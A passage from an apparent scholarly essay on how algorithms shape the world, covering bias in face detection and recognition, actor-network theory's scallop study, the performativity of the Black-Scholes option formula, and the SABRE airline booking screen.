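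The line between organising and spam now has to be drawn within the text itself. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a review of 45 studies, points out that a helpful rewrite and a hidden instruction meant to hijack the model both work by changing the words that the engine reads. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) presents a method for rewriting pages to beat their competitors, and its ethics statement acknowledges that others could use the same techniques to manipulate answers with invented citations. The method's prompts forbid such inventions, but an AI search engine can judge only the finished page. Publishers who lose their place have less information than Savage did, because in 2012 Google had published a list of 40 changes that outsiders could argue about.

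## Cameras that did not find dark-skinned faces

In December 2009, a YouTube video showed two people testing a new Hewlett-Packard (HP) computer with a webcam that was supposed to follow the user's face. The webcam followed Wanda Zamen, who is white, but not Desi Cryer, who is Black. Cryer joked that "Hewlett-Packard computers are racist", and the video drew millions of views. HP apologised and within a few weeks sent out a software update that changed thousands of cameras already in use.

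Sandvig and colleagues pair the video with a much older case from film historian Richard Dyer's book *White* (1997). When photographers turned to portraits in the 1840s, they experimented with chemistry, aperture, development time and artificial light. White skin was difficult to photograph because it tended to wash out or turn an unrealistic red. Photographers solved that problem, and from then on the trade treated white faces as the norm and all others as a special difficulty. As late as the 1970s, 3M graded videotape with a pale orange television test signal called "skin", which technicians could use without having to think about whose skin it represented.

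People inside HP had apparently not noticed the problem with the camera, though it was obvious to Cryer. This fits Bowker and Star's point that a thing can be natural to one community and strange to another. Sandvig and colleagues are less consistent about responsibility. They call it fruitless to assign any in either case, since probably nobody meant to be racist, but they also call the lack of testing on Black skin a notable mistake. The second judgement is better, because a company can be responsible for something it failed to check, whatever it intended.

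### Four ways to find a face

Finding a face in a picture, which computer scientists call localisation or detection, is a different task from recognising whose face it is. HP's camera only had to find faces, and Sandvig and colleagues describe four of the many published methods its makers could have chosen. They do not know which one HP used, but guess that it was a feature-based method.

A feature-based method looks for a pattern of light and dark blobs where the eyes, cheekbones and nose should be. Sandvig and colleagues say this method has difficulty with dark skin because it relies on contrast between the skin and the whites of the eyes. That explanation is odd, since the whites of the eyes stand out more against dark skin than against light skin. A more likely problem is that poor lighting reduces the contrast between the shadowed eye sockets and brighter cheeks of a dark-skinned face.

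Suppose the software accepts a face only if the cheeks are at least 40 points brighter than the eye sockets, on a scale from 0 to 255. In a dim room, a light-skinned face might measure 90 at the cheeks and 30 at the eyes, a difference of 60. A dark-skinned face might measure 45 and 20, a difference of 25, so the software misses it. If the light doubles, the second face measures 90 and 40, and the software finds it. This would fit the HP cameras, which failed in some common lighting conditions but not in all. An engineer who divided the two numbers instead of subtracting them would get 2.25 for that face at both light levels. The choice between these methods can therefore determine whether the software finds a dark-skinned face in dim light, even though neither method includes a rule about skin colour.

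Another method compares the picture with a preset palette of skin colours, so somebody has to decide which colours count as skin. Edge detection treats a face as an outline against a background, so skin colour matters less, but a person with dark hair in front of a dark wall may be hard to find. The fourth method is machine learning, in which engineers supply example pictures and a statistical procedure finds what the faces have in common. A face is then whatever resembles the examples. Sandvig and colleagues conclude that the choice of algorithm "delegates the ability to define a face".

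### A published rule for skin

The preset palette is the easiest method to inspect, and Sandvig and colleagues quote a real one. Margaret Fleck, David Forsyth and Christoph Bregler published it in 1996 in *Finding Naked People*. Their program looked for long shapes that could be connected limbs, and for skin-coloured pixels within them. Hue is the kind of colour a pixel has, and saturation is how strong the colour is. A pixel counts as skin if it falls in either of two ranges:

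- hue between 110 and 150, with saturation between 20 and 60
- hue between 130 and 170, with saturation between 30 and 130

(On the scale used here, 90 is red and 180 is yellow. On an ordinary colour wheel, 120 would be green.)

Here is what the rule does with four invented pixels.

| Pixel | Hue | Saturation | First range | Second range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forearm in daylight | 135 | 50 | Inside | Inside | Skin |
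| The same forearm under a reddish lamp | 128 | 82 | Saturation too high | Hue too low | Not skin |
| Another person's forearm | 160 | 100 | Hue too high | Inside | Skin |
| A wooden table | 155 | 70 | Hue too high | Inside | Skin |

Under the lamp, the same person's forearm misses the second range by two points of hue. Sandvig and colleagues say that differences in natural light between climates could have the same effect, so identical software might work acceptably in Singapore and produce racist results in Finland, or the reverse. They also report that the formula's makers had to adjust it because the first version was skewed too far towards light skin.

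Anyone can find these weaknesses with pencil and paper, unlike weaknesses in Twitter's Trends or Google's ranking. Determining whose skin falls outside the ranges also requires photographs of many people in many kinds of light.

### Race preset, learned or merely recorded

To test whether an algorithm can itself be racist, Sandvig and colleagues imagine a surveillance system for airports and train stations. Software picks out footage that may deserve attention and shows it to a human operator trained to disregard race. The researchers define racism here as an inappropriate or unmerited use of race in judging who might be a threat, and they look for it in both the algorithm's rules and its results.

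In their first scenario, the software selects people by a preset skin colour, using a rule like Fleck's. It might fail to recognise some people as people. Even if it worked perfectly, somebody could use it for racist ends. But not every use would be racist, because police may have a good reason to include skin colour among many attributes when they look for a particular person. Skin colour as a camera sensor records it is also a poor guide to race. Judged by its results, the algorithm cannot be racist by itself, though it can help to make a whole system racist.

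Judged by rules, an algorithm can be racist on its own. Some people hold that nobody should consider race for any purpose, an argument that campaigners in California and Michigan used to end affirmative action in university admissions. On this view, any code that refers to skin tone is wrong. Sandvig and colleagues say they do not hold this view. Their clearest argument for calling an algorithm racist on its own, as their title does, therefore depends on a principle they do not accept.

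The principle also has strange results when applied to their own cases. By this standard, Fleck's formula would be just as objectionable after its makers adjusted it to include more people as it was before. A feature-based camera like HP's would be acceptable, because its method doesn't refer to skin colour. The principle would also make faulty cameras harder to fix, since an engineer who wants a camera to work for dark-skinned people has to consider their skin.

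In the second scenario, engineers train the software on the decisions of past operators, who flagged mostly people of one race as suspicious. The software may then select by race without containing any category for it, and the new operator may see only people of that race without knowing why. Sandvig and colleagues say the designer might not foresee this, but that whoever deploys the system could have a duty to examine the training data. The scenario does not cover software that learns too little about some people because they hardly appear in the data, a problem closer to what happened to Cryer.

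In the third scenario, the software records race but does not act on it. It might save the information for a second program, or let the operator choose among several ways of sorting the footage. Sandvig and colleagues see less potential for racist results here, especially if the operator has a choice. They seem to underestimate the risk of saving the information. Whoever writes the second program may treat a guess about someone's race as a fact, without knowing that the first program based it on a few pixels showing a person under a station lamp.

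### Virtue, consequences and rules

Three kinds of ethics underlie these scenarios, and Sandvig and colleagues find all of them in the code of conduct of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists. Its members must be honest (a virtue), avoid harm (a consequence) and respect copyright (a rule).

The concept of virtue does not fit algorithms well. When programmers call an algorithm "fair", "greedy" or even "vindictive", they are naming a technique. A fair allocation algorithm, for instance, gives each flow of data its turn. A virtue is a disposition to act well in situations nobody foresaw, and a person who applies one rule rigidly in every case shows a vice. Virtue also requires a mind, and Sandvig and colleagues grant algorithms agency but not intention.

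Consequences are the easiest to work with. Sandvig and his colleagues argue that although one algorithm may do different things in different places, it may also do the same thing in many places, and society needs to detect such trends. They cite Matthew Crain's study of web advertising in the late 1990s. DoubleClick chose advertisements by linking people's browsing to their identities and past purchases, while Google inferred what they wanted from search terms. DoubleClick's method needed huge databases about named individuals, so it made identity theft and invasion of privacy more likely wherever anyone used it. Crain could not have explained the difference without looking at how each method worked, or at which data each company happened to own.

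Rules seem the least promising, because few accepted rules apply to a procedure itself. Sandvig and colleagues still think some could exist. For example, a program that sends email under a false sender address breaks the email protocol, and one can call it wrong on that ground even if every message bounces. Sandvig and colleagues leave open whether a useful set of such rules can exist. Their own racial example suggests that the rules would need careful drafting.

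### Reading the algorithm or studying its setting

Sandvig and colleagues attribute the warnings against studying an algorithm apart from its setting to Daniel Neyland and Nick Seaver, and the caution against reading code to Mike Ananny. Gillespie's later warning about built-in values, in his study of the "Santorum" result, is similar. The dispute is friendly. Sandvig and colleagues began their article as a response to Neyland at a symposium, and they thank Ananny in it.

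Sandvig and colleagues make three points in reply. First, a call to study algorithms in context is really a call to judge them by their consequences, which does not stop anyone from reading the algorithms as well. Second, many algorithms are in textbooks, and they call it "silly" to assume that all of them are unknowable. Third, the choice among algorithms matters. If one face-finding method became the accepted default, engineers would build it into larger programs, and later engineers might use it without knowing. Interviews with those later engineers would then miss the component causing the harm.

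The third point is good, and Fleck's rule supports the second. Neyland's side is still right that nobody can identify a harm from the ranges of hue. The reply is a good defence of reading code, but a weaker defence of the claim that one can judge the code by itself.

It runs into more trouble with learned systems, which now do nearly all of this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how engineers train one. They show a neural network two pictures and adjust its internal numbers to raise a similarity score if the pictures show the same person and lower it if they do not. An outsider can read this training procedure, but it contains nothing about skin. The network stores what it has learned in tens of millions of numbers, and reading them would not reveal a rule like Fleck's. Companies also seldom disclose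 which pictures they used.

Experiments can do some of what reading did. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, labelled some 16,000 images from a standard face-detection collection by perceived ethnicity and sex. They first removed very blurred, hidden or tiny faces, so that a batch of bad photographs could not pass for a problem with one group. Then they trained a detector several times, each time leaving one group out. Detection was notably worse for Black faces, and leaving Black people out of the training data widened the gaps between groups more than leaving out any other ethnic group did. (One person did all the labelling, so the categories deserve some caution.)

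That is still a study of technical details, as Sandvig and colleagues wanted, but the details are in the data rather than in a rule. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used software to estimate skin tones in several widely used face collections. None of them, including those that researchers had built to test fairness, had a significant share of faces in the darker half of a ten-step scale.

However, one cannot infer how a system behaves from the faults in its data alone, so somebody has to test it. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) tested a current program for finding people, trained on a collection in which earlier research had found considerable bias. The gaps between groups were generally small, and the program did better on darker skin than on lighter. This result does not contradict Moussi and colleagues, because the program looks for whole people rather than faces.

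### Error gaps since *Gender Shades*

The best-known test of this kind is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru examined commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) summarises the result as nearly perfect accuracy for lighter-skinned men and error rates above 30 per cent for darker-skinned women. An average can easily hide such a gap. If a program misclassifies 1 per cent of 900 faces and 30 per cent of another 100, it is still right about 96 per cent of the time.

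Those programs are now outdated, but differences between skin tones remain in related tasks. *TrustSkin* (Cabanas, Pedro and Mery, 2025) studied software that detects emotions in faces. The share of correct detections differed by up to 11 percentage points between skin-tone groups, and dark-skinned faces made up only about 2 per cent of the data.

Face recognition has the most thorough measurements, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests programs that companies submit. A program can miss a true match between two pictures of one person, or it can wrongly match two different people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes missed matches largely to poor pictures, including under-exposed pictures of dark-skinned people, the same problem Dyer described. Differences between groups are fairly small for missed matches but much larger for false matches,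 which occur even in excellent photographs. NIST explains that similarity scores can be higher for one group than for another, and that too few examples of the group in training can cause this.

A small shift in scores has a large effect. Suppose the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve, and the system's owner sets the cutoff four standard deviations above group A's average. About 3 pairs in 100,000 will exceed it by chance. If group B's curve is one standard deviation higher, the same cutoff is only three standard deviations above B's average, and about 135 pairs in 100,000 will exceed it, 43 times as many. With a looser cutoff, two standard deviations above A's average, the rates are 2.3 and 15.9 per cent, a ratio of only 7. Using one cutoff for everybody is neutral only if a given score means the same thing for every group.

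NIST's figures are similar in size. The Federation of American Scientists reports that, among the ten best programs, the false match rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. For the top program in March 2025, the rate for West African women over 65 was 358 times the rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. This last ratio is uncertain because it divides one noisy estimate by another. Cameras and the share of wrongly labelled photographs may also differ between countries. The chief scientist of one face recognition company puts the gap between racial groups in practice at about 1.5 times. Outsiders cannot check that number, but different cutoffs may explain part of the disagreement.

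Better programs have not eliminated the gaps. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that the ranking of the best programs had changed but the differences between groups had persisted. According to the Federation of American Scientists, some companies reduced their gaps from one version to the next, while others increased them. The choice of algorithm therefore matters, as Sandvig and colleagues said, but buying the most accurate one does not guarantee similar accuracy across groups.

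*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in November with the kinds of pictures that investigators use. It found negligible differences between groups on passport photographs. (NIST did find gaps on good portraits, but it compares over a billion pairs and can measure errors that may be too rare for a smaller study.) The differences were large on stills and video from security cameras. On video, one system falsely matched Indonesian faces at 2.5 times the average rate and Afro-Caribbean faces at twice the average rate. More accurate systems did not have smaller gaps. The seven systems with complete results agreed on whether errors were more or less common than average for 15 of the 18 groups. Replacing one system with another may therefore not help much.

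The same study also shows that the face-finding step can still distort every step after it. One system required a minimum distance between the eyes, and at the default setting it found no face in 22 per cent of the images, mostly small faces from security cameras. Lowering the minimum cut the failures to 3.3 per cent. A tester who kept the default and counted only the faces found would have dropped most of the difficult pictures without noticing.

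People also set the cutoff for a match and decide what to do with one. The United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition by March 2026, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face and police arrested him without corroborating evidence. The software made an error, but an officer who knew how unreliable a match from such a picture is would not have relied on it.

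British police forces use software to compare pictures of suspects with more than 19 million custody photographs. A government-commissioned test measured how often the software returned a match for someone who was not in the database. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives the rates as 0.04 per cent for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. For Black women the rate was 9.9 per cent, against 0.4 per cent for Black men. These rates came from a lower setting of the software, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

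Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces had successfully lobbied to use the system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Nobody could have learned about this lobbying from the code. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) from the ICO, which oversees data protection, a deputy commissioner called it disappointing that her office "had not previously been told" about the bias. The Home Office says it has since bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias. A small test can miss a large gap, so this result is more reassuring if the testers ran many searches.

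## Scallops, option prices and whether technical things act

Police arrested Christopher Gatlin after software matched him to a grainy picture. Without the match they might never have looked for him, so the software made a difference. It is harder to say whether the software acted in the sense that the officers did, and the answer bears on who or what is responsible for such an error. Sociologists of science have argued about this question since the 1980s, starting with a study of scallops. Sandvig and colleagues, who asked whether a single algorithm could be racist, took a middle position by granting algorithms agency but not intention.

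Much of the argument concerns actor-network theory, which Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law developed in the 1980s. Its followers explain how a fact or a technology becomes established by tracing everything that has to hold together for it to work, including people, instruments, animals and documents. Latour later proposed a simple test: something is an actor if it makes a difference to what happens. A speed bump is an actor by this test because drivers slow down for it, and so is a ranking algorithm.

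### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

By the early 1970s, scallops had almost vanished from the fishing grounds at Brest, in Brittany, and catches at St Brieuc Bay were falling. Three French researchers had seen Japanese growers hang collectors in the sea for scallop larvae to anchor to and grow on in safety. They wanted to try this at St Brieuc, but the French species was different, and nobody knew whether its larvae anchored to anything. Callon's *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (1986) follows the attempt through four overlapping stages.

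In problematisation, the researchers defined everyone's problem so that solving it required their own work. The fishermen needed a future income, other scientists lacked knowledge of the species, and the scallops were dying out. According to the researchers, all of them depended on the answer to one question, whether these larvae anchor. Callon calls such a question an obligatory passage point.

The next stage, interessement, means putting something between an ally and whatever might pull it away. The researchers put the larvae in fine-netted bags, which kept out starfish and sheltered them from currents and dredges. They also held a series of meetings with the fishermen's representatives and showed them graphs of the shrinking stock.

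Enrolment is the bargaining by which each party takes up its role. Most of the difficulties here came from conditions in the sea. Larvae attached best where the tides were weak and within five metres of the bottom. They grew more slowly on straw or broom, which blocked the flow of water. Other scientists accepted the results on condition that the researchers acknowledged earlier work that had predicted them. The fishermen's representatives agreed to everything without discussion.

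In mobilisation, a few come to represent many. About a hundred larvae represented all the scallops in the bay, and a few delegates represented the fishermen. The researchers counted the larvae, turned the counts into tables and curves, and showed these to a meeting in Brest in November 1974. They could now speak for both groups, saying that the scallops anchored and that the fishermen wanted to restock the bay.

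The project then failed. When the researchers repeated the experiment in later years, the collectors stayed empty. The young scallops from the first experiment were growing in a protected part of the bay, and one Christmas Eve a crowd of fishermen dredged them up. Callon describes both events in the same terms, as a rebellion of the many against the few who had represented them.

Callon chose this odd way of talking because he thought sociologists of science were being unfair. They had learned to treat scientists' claims about nature as open to question, but they still treated their own claims about society as solid, and used social classes or interests to explain why a scientific dispute ended as it did. In 1972 nobody knew what the fishermen would do any better than they knew what the larvae would do, so he resolved to use one vocabulary for both, a rule he calls generalised symmetry. He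 does not credit scallops with thoughts, and when he writes that they want to survive, he adds "no matter what mechanisms explain this impulse".

The method explains the project's failure well. The researchers' authority depended on both the larvae and the fishermen, and it failed with both. A history that blamed only greed or only the currents would miss half of this. But using the same vocabulary for both hides a difference. The fishermen could be reproached for breaking a promise their delegates had made, whereas the larvae had promised nothing. Callon compares a larva's anchoring to a vote, but a voter, unlike a larva, knows that the vote will be counted.

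### Instruments, black boxes and a door closer

Latour and Steve Woolgar had already described a step like the one from larvae to curves in *Laboratory Life* (1979), based on Latour's two years in a California laboratory that studied hormones. They use "inscription device" for any arrangement of apparatus that turns a substance into a figure or diagram that a scientist can use in an argument. Technicians ran samples from rats through machines that printed columns of numbers. Once somebody had drawn a curve from the numbers, everyone discussed the curve and forgot the rats. Latour and Woolgar argued that nobody could say the substance existed without the test that detected it. For algorithms, it is enough to make the weaker claim that people stop discussing whatever the apparatus does not record.

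An instrument can also conceal old disputes. Physicists once argued about the principles behind the mass spectrometer, but a chemist who uses one to identify a compound does not reopen the argument. In *Science in Action* (1987), Latour calls such a thing a black box, borrowing the engineers' term for a component whose users need to know only what goes in and what comes out. This is close to naturalisation as Bowker and Star describe it, but expense is an additional cause, because a sceptic who doubts a published curve must doubt the instrument too, and soon needs a laboratory of his own.

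Latour's most useful example is the mechanical door closer, which he discusses in a 1988 essay. It replaces a porter, who would have to be paid and might wander off, but it pushes back against everyone with the same force, so small children and frail old people may be unable to get in. Probably no one wanted to keep them out, but the force of the spring still reflects an assumption that people who use doors are strong.

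### A formula for the price of an option

The scallop study offers little to measure, since the collectors held larvae in one season but not later. Financial markets produce a daily record of prices, so researchers can examine whether a theory changed what it described. Callon argued in the 1990s that economics helps to shape the economy as well as describing it. This effect is called performativity, a term that comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that a person who says "I apologise" is making an apology rather than reporting one.

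In *Constructing a market, performing theory*, Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo (2003) applied the idea to the Chicago Board Options Exchange and to a formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973, the year the exchange opened. Robert C. Merton, a colleague of Black and Scholes, had given the formula a more rigorous basis.

A call option is the right to buy a share at a set price, the strike price, on or before a set date. The formula needs five inputs to say what this right is worth:

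- the share's present price
- the strike price
- the time left
- the riskless rate of interest, roughly what a government pays to borrow
- the volatility, or how much the share's price swings about

A trader can look up the first four but has to estimate the volatility. The formula does not include whether the share is likely to rise, which amazed even Scholes.

A toy example shows why. Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $110 or $90 tomorrow. An option to buy it for $100 will then be worth $10 or nothing. Suppose a trader buys half a share for $50, borrowing $45 of that without interest. Tomorrow the half share will be worth $55 or $45, and once he has repaid the loan he will have $10 or nothing, just as with the option. The package costs him $5, so the option should cost $5 too, however likely the share is to rise. If the option sold for $7, he could sell it, buy the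 package and keep $2 without risk. If the share could instead move by $20 either way, the same reasoning would give a price of $10.

Black, Scholes and Merton did this for a price that moves continuously, with a trader who keeps adjusting the package. They had to assume that trading costs nothing, that anyone can borrow freely at the riskless rate, and that selling borrowed shares carries no penalty. They also assumed that price changes follow a version of the bell curve, which makes enormous jumps almost impossible. In *An Equation and Its Worlds*, MacKenzie (2003) calls the assumptions about market conditions "wildly unrealistic" for 1973.

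### Prices move towards the formula

Black and Scholes first tested the formula on a broker's records from the old, informal options market in New York. Prices matched the formula only approximately, and sellers tended to get more than it predicted.

It was worse in Chicago. MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, describe how the trader Mathew Gladstein arranged for Scholes and Merton to supply him with theoretical prices for the exchange's first day, 26 April 1973. The market's prices were 30 to 40 per cent higher. (In the toy example, options worth $5 would be selling for $6.50 to $7.) Gladstein rang Scholes in a panic and told him, "Your model is a joke." Scholes checked, rang back and persuaded him that the market was wrong. Gladstein then ran down the hall to ask his firm for more money to trade with.

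Black sold traders sheets of theoretical prices, with instructions for finding pairs of options whose prices were inconsistent with each other. The method was to run the formula backwards, from an option's market price to the size of the swing it implied. In the toy example, the option's price is half the size of the swing, so a market price of $7 implies a swing of $14. If another option on the same share, expiring on the same day, implies a swing of $10, then by the formula one of them is mispriced. The trader sells the more expensive one and buys the cheaper one. Trades like these push the two prices back into line.

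The most important statistical test of the formula was whether options on the same share with the same expiry date all implied the same volatility. Traders who followed Black's instructions therefore helped the formula pass.

According to MacKenzie, the gaps between market prices and the formula had become too small to matter economically by the second half of the 1970s. Gaps too small to profit from could still exist on most days, and Black (1976), in *All That's Wrong with the Black-Scholes Model*, told his subscribers that an option's price rarely equaled its calculated value exactly.

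Some of the model's assumptions also became more accurate. A Federal Reserve rule, Regulation T, limited how much anyone could borrow to buy shares. Regulators used the model to relax this limit for professional options dealers. Those whose shareholdings stayed close to the ratio the formula prescribed could borrow the whole cost, as the model assumed. Trading costs fell too, though mainly for other reasons.

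The formula also made options respectable. One regulator had compared them to "marijuana and thalidomide", and the exchange's founders had long fought the suspicion that options were just bets. The exchange's lawyer, Burton Rissman, credited the formula with ending such talk. He had an interest in the exchange's good name, but he had also handled the complaints himself. Before long, traders at a Chicago firm were discussing each morning whether to buy or sell "volatility". This is a good example of naturalisation, because the volatility they meant was a number that people could obtain only by running an option-pricing model backwards.

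### The crash of 1987

In 1976 the economist Hayne Leland saw that investors could use the formula's reasoning to protect themselves against falling prices. Suppose a share costs $100 and moves $10 up or down in each of two periods, and cash earns no interest. An investor has $105 and wants to be sure of finishing with at least $100. She starts with half a share and $55 in cash. If the price rises to $110, she spends the $55 on another half share, and the whole share she then owns cannot finish below $100. If the price falls to $90, she sells her half share for $45 and has $100 in cash.

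The plan works as long as she can sell at $90. But it requires her to sell when the price falls, and by 1987 many large institutions were following some version of it, known as portfolio insurance. If they all sell together, the price falls further, and the plan then requires them to sell more.

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 per cent, its worst day ever. S&P 500 index futures, the contracts that portfolio insurers mostly used, fell 29 per cent. The economists Jens Jackwerth and Mark Rubinstein calculated that, if prices moved as the formula assumed, the probability of a fall that large in the futures was one in 10¹⁶⁰.

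After the crash, options on the same underlying asset no longer implied the same volatility. Options that protected against a large fall became more expensive than the formula's prices, and the pattern has persisted. MacKenzie and Bamford call this sort of outcome counterperformativity, in which using a model makes the world less like it. They add that nobody can be certain how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash.

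The later failure matters to the argument because the earlier success has a more ordinary explanation, which is that the formula may have been right and traders took a few years to learn it. MacKenzie replies that the fit should then have lasted. This reply is good but incomplete, since the right price for protection against a crash may itself have risen once everybody had seen one. The history counts against the idea that traders discovered a timeless truth, but it doesn't prove that the formula, rather than something else, moved prices in the 1970s.

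### How much credit the formula deserves

The obvious rival explanation is the exchange, which opened within weeks of the formula's publication and brought in professionals whose competition to buy and sell standard contracts would have lowered prices anyway. Mixon (2009), in *Option Markets Implied Volatility*, concludes that the exchanges caused the boom in trading and that the formula only refined what option traders were already doing. Chambers, in *Commodity Option Pricing Efficiency Before Black Scholes Merton*, suggests that traders between the world wars could judge a fair price by intuition, which raises similar doubts about the formula's influence.

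*On Performativity* (2017) rejects the thesis more directly, taking the crash as proof that the financial world never fitted the theory behind the model. The disagreement is partly about what had to fit the theory. Option prices matched the formula closely for about a decade, but the assumption that enormous jumps almost never happen was probably false throughout, and nobody found out until the crash.

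Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, worries instead that the standard may be too low. A market consists of things people do, so any theory they use in it is "performed" in some sense, which is not very interesting. MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, tries to address this by separating the claims that using a theory has no effect, that it has some effect, that it makes the world more like the theory, and that it makes the world less like the theory. Each claim needs more evidence than the fact that people use the theory.

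MacKenzie also argues that not just any formula could have become self-confirming. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake that doubled every price, he argues, buyers who relied on the formula would have lost money steadily until they abandoned it. The click loop in the "Santorum" case had no such check, and either of two equally good pages could have stayed on top. The option formula could become self-confirming only because its prices were fairly close to ones traders could accept.

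Gaming can also make a model less accurate. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, credit-rating agencies let banks download the software that rated bundles of mortgages and other debts. Banks then searched for the highest-yielding bundle that would still get a top rating, which in practice meant the riskiest one. MacKenzie and Bamford report that some of these securities defaulted at around a hundred times the rate Standard & Poor's had assumed in 2006. The assumption had been reasonable given past experience, but the bankers' use of the software changed what went into the bundles. Dan Savage's readers similarly made Google's assumption about links less reliable.

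### Who can testify for a scallop

Harry Collins and Steven Yearley attacked Callon's study in *Epistemological Chicken* (1992), an essay named after the game in which the last person to get out of the road wins. They thought sociologists of science had been competing to hold the most daring position, and that Callon's only looked daring. If the behaviour of scallops helps to explain what happened in the bay, somebody has to establish how the scallops behaved. That is work for marine biologists, and Callon is not one. He must therefore either take the researchers' word for it, which gives up the sociologist's independence, or do the biology himself. Since only humans can report what scallops do, Collins and Yearley thought the sociologist should study how some humans come to be believed.

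Callon and Latour replied in the same volume that their critics had imagined a single scale from nature to society, on which anyone who moved away from social explanations must be moving back towards the scientists. They wanted to explain how people come to sort the world into natural and social things, so they could not start by assuming that division. They argued that an analyst should not decide in advance what people or scallops can do, but they did not claim that the two are alike.

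The reply answers the charge of siding with the scientists better than the point about evidence. Callon learned about the larvae from the researchers. When the collectors stayed empty, he could offer only their list of possible reasons, such as currents, water temperature and predators, and he says this was their interpretation.

Collins and Yearley's point applies to option prices too, although they look objective. Rubinstein, who ran the most thorough early tests of the formula, discarded every record from the first and last 1,000 seconds of the trading day because he considered those prices artificial. He had been an options trader and was probably right, but a person still decided which prices counted. The difficulty is often milder with algorithms, because an outsider can sometimes enter the same input as the maker and see the output.

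Andrew Pickering, who edited the volume, took a position between the two sides in *The Mangle of Practice* (1995). One of his cases is the bubble chamber, a tank of hot liquid in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles. Donald Glaser invented it in the early 1950s because he wanted to study cosmic rays without joining a huge laboratory. A particle's arrival could trigger an older type of detector, but in Glaser's chamber the trace faded too quickly for that. He had to prepare the liquid before the particle arrived, and cosmic rays arrive unpredictably. He ended up taking the chamber to particle accelerators, where he could time the arrivals, and so joined the large-laboratory science he had hoped to avoid.

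Pickering calls this pattern resistance and accommodation. The material got in the way of Glaser's plan, he changed it, and nobody could have predicted where the process would end. The material world has agency in this account, but only Glaser had a plan. The description suits software well, because Gillespie's search engineers, who adjust a ranking until the results look right, are also working with something that surprises them.

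Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, distinguishes more sharply between people and machines. In the early 1980s she filmed people trying to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. The copier could register that somebody had pressed a button or moved a document, but not the puzzled conversation in front of it, so it might display the next instruction to people who had already gone wrong. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), Suchman accepts that people and machines shape each other, but she denies that they do so equally. People have far more to go on when interpreting the machine than it has when responding to them. People also set up the arrangement in which both take part, so they are responsible for it.

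### What one can say of an algorithm

It is reasonable, then, to say that an algorithm makes a difference. We can sometimes show this by finding a moment when the algorithm changed and little else did, as when Google's ranking for "Santorum" changed overnight. It is also reasonable to say that an algorithm does work that somebody has delegated to it, as a building's owner delegates a porter's work to a door closer. We can then ask who delegated the work, what they specified and whether they checked the results.

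These studies give no reason to say that an algorithm intends anything. The option formula had enormous effects without having aims, Callon sets the scallops' motives aside, and Pickering and Suchman both attribute planning only to people. The studies don't prove that no machine could have intentions, but they explain their cases without attributing intentions to nonhumans. Since even a speed bump can make a difference, blaming an algorithm for a result or crediting an AI as an author requires a further argument.

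In *We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (2017), Florian Jaton draws on fieldwork in a computer science laboratory to show where delegation begins. The group wanted software that could find the parts of a photograph that catch the eye. Before they could write it, they needed a set of correct answers, so they collected photographs and paid online workers to mark what stood out. They then judged an algorithm by how well it reproduced those marks. The workers stood for human attention in general, much as a hundred larvae stood for the scallops of the bay. Anyone who later used the software would inherit the workers' judgement without meeting them.

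Daniel Neyland's *The Everyday Life of an Algorithm* (2019) follows a case in which delegation worked less well. A European project was developing surveillance software for airports and train stations that would, among other things, detect abandoned luggage. A guard can recognise an abandoned bag without being able to say exactly how, but the software needed a rule. The team therefore had to decide what shape counts as a bag, what shape counts as a person, how far apart the two must be, and for how long. Each answer encoded an assumption about how travellers behave, and the system performed poorly when the team tried it in real buildings.

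For *A not quite random walk* (2017), Malte Ziewitz went walking with a companion and used an algorithm, a rule made up on the spot, to choose which way to go. They kept having to decide how the rule applied to the street in front of them, and they only sometimes talked as if the algorithm had chosen the way.

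## The airline booking screen and the proposal to audit algorithms

The laboratory and airport teams that Jaton and Neyland followed were trying to make software do a job well. American Airlines wanted its booking system to serve travel agents and also to sell American's seats, and for some years it did both. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) begin *Auditing Algorithms* with this case, then propose that outsiders test algorithms much as researchers have long tested landlords and employers.

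### Screen science

American Airlines built SABRE, the Semi-Automatic Business Research Environment, with IBM. The system cut the time to book a seat from as much as three hours to a few minutes. By the mid-1970s travel agents could book through SABRE terminals in their offices. The terminals listed other airlines' flights as well as American's, because an agent would have had little use for a system that covered only one airline.

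American Airlines employees learned that agents tended to book the first flight on the list, even when another fitted the request better. In a 1982 company study, agents chose the top line more than half the time and a flight on the first screen 92 per cent of the time. The order of the list was therefore worth a lot of money, and the employees who worked on it called their work "screen science".

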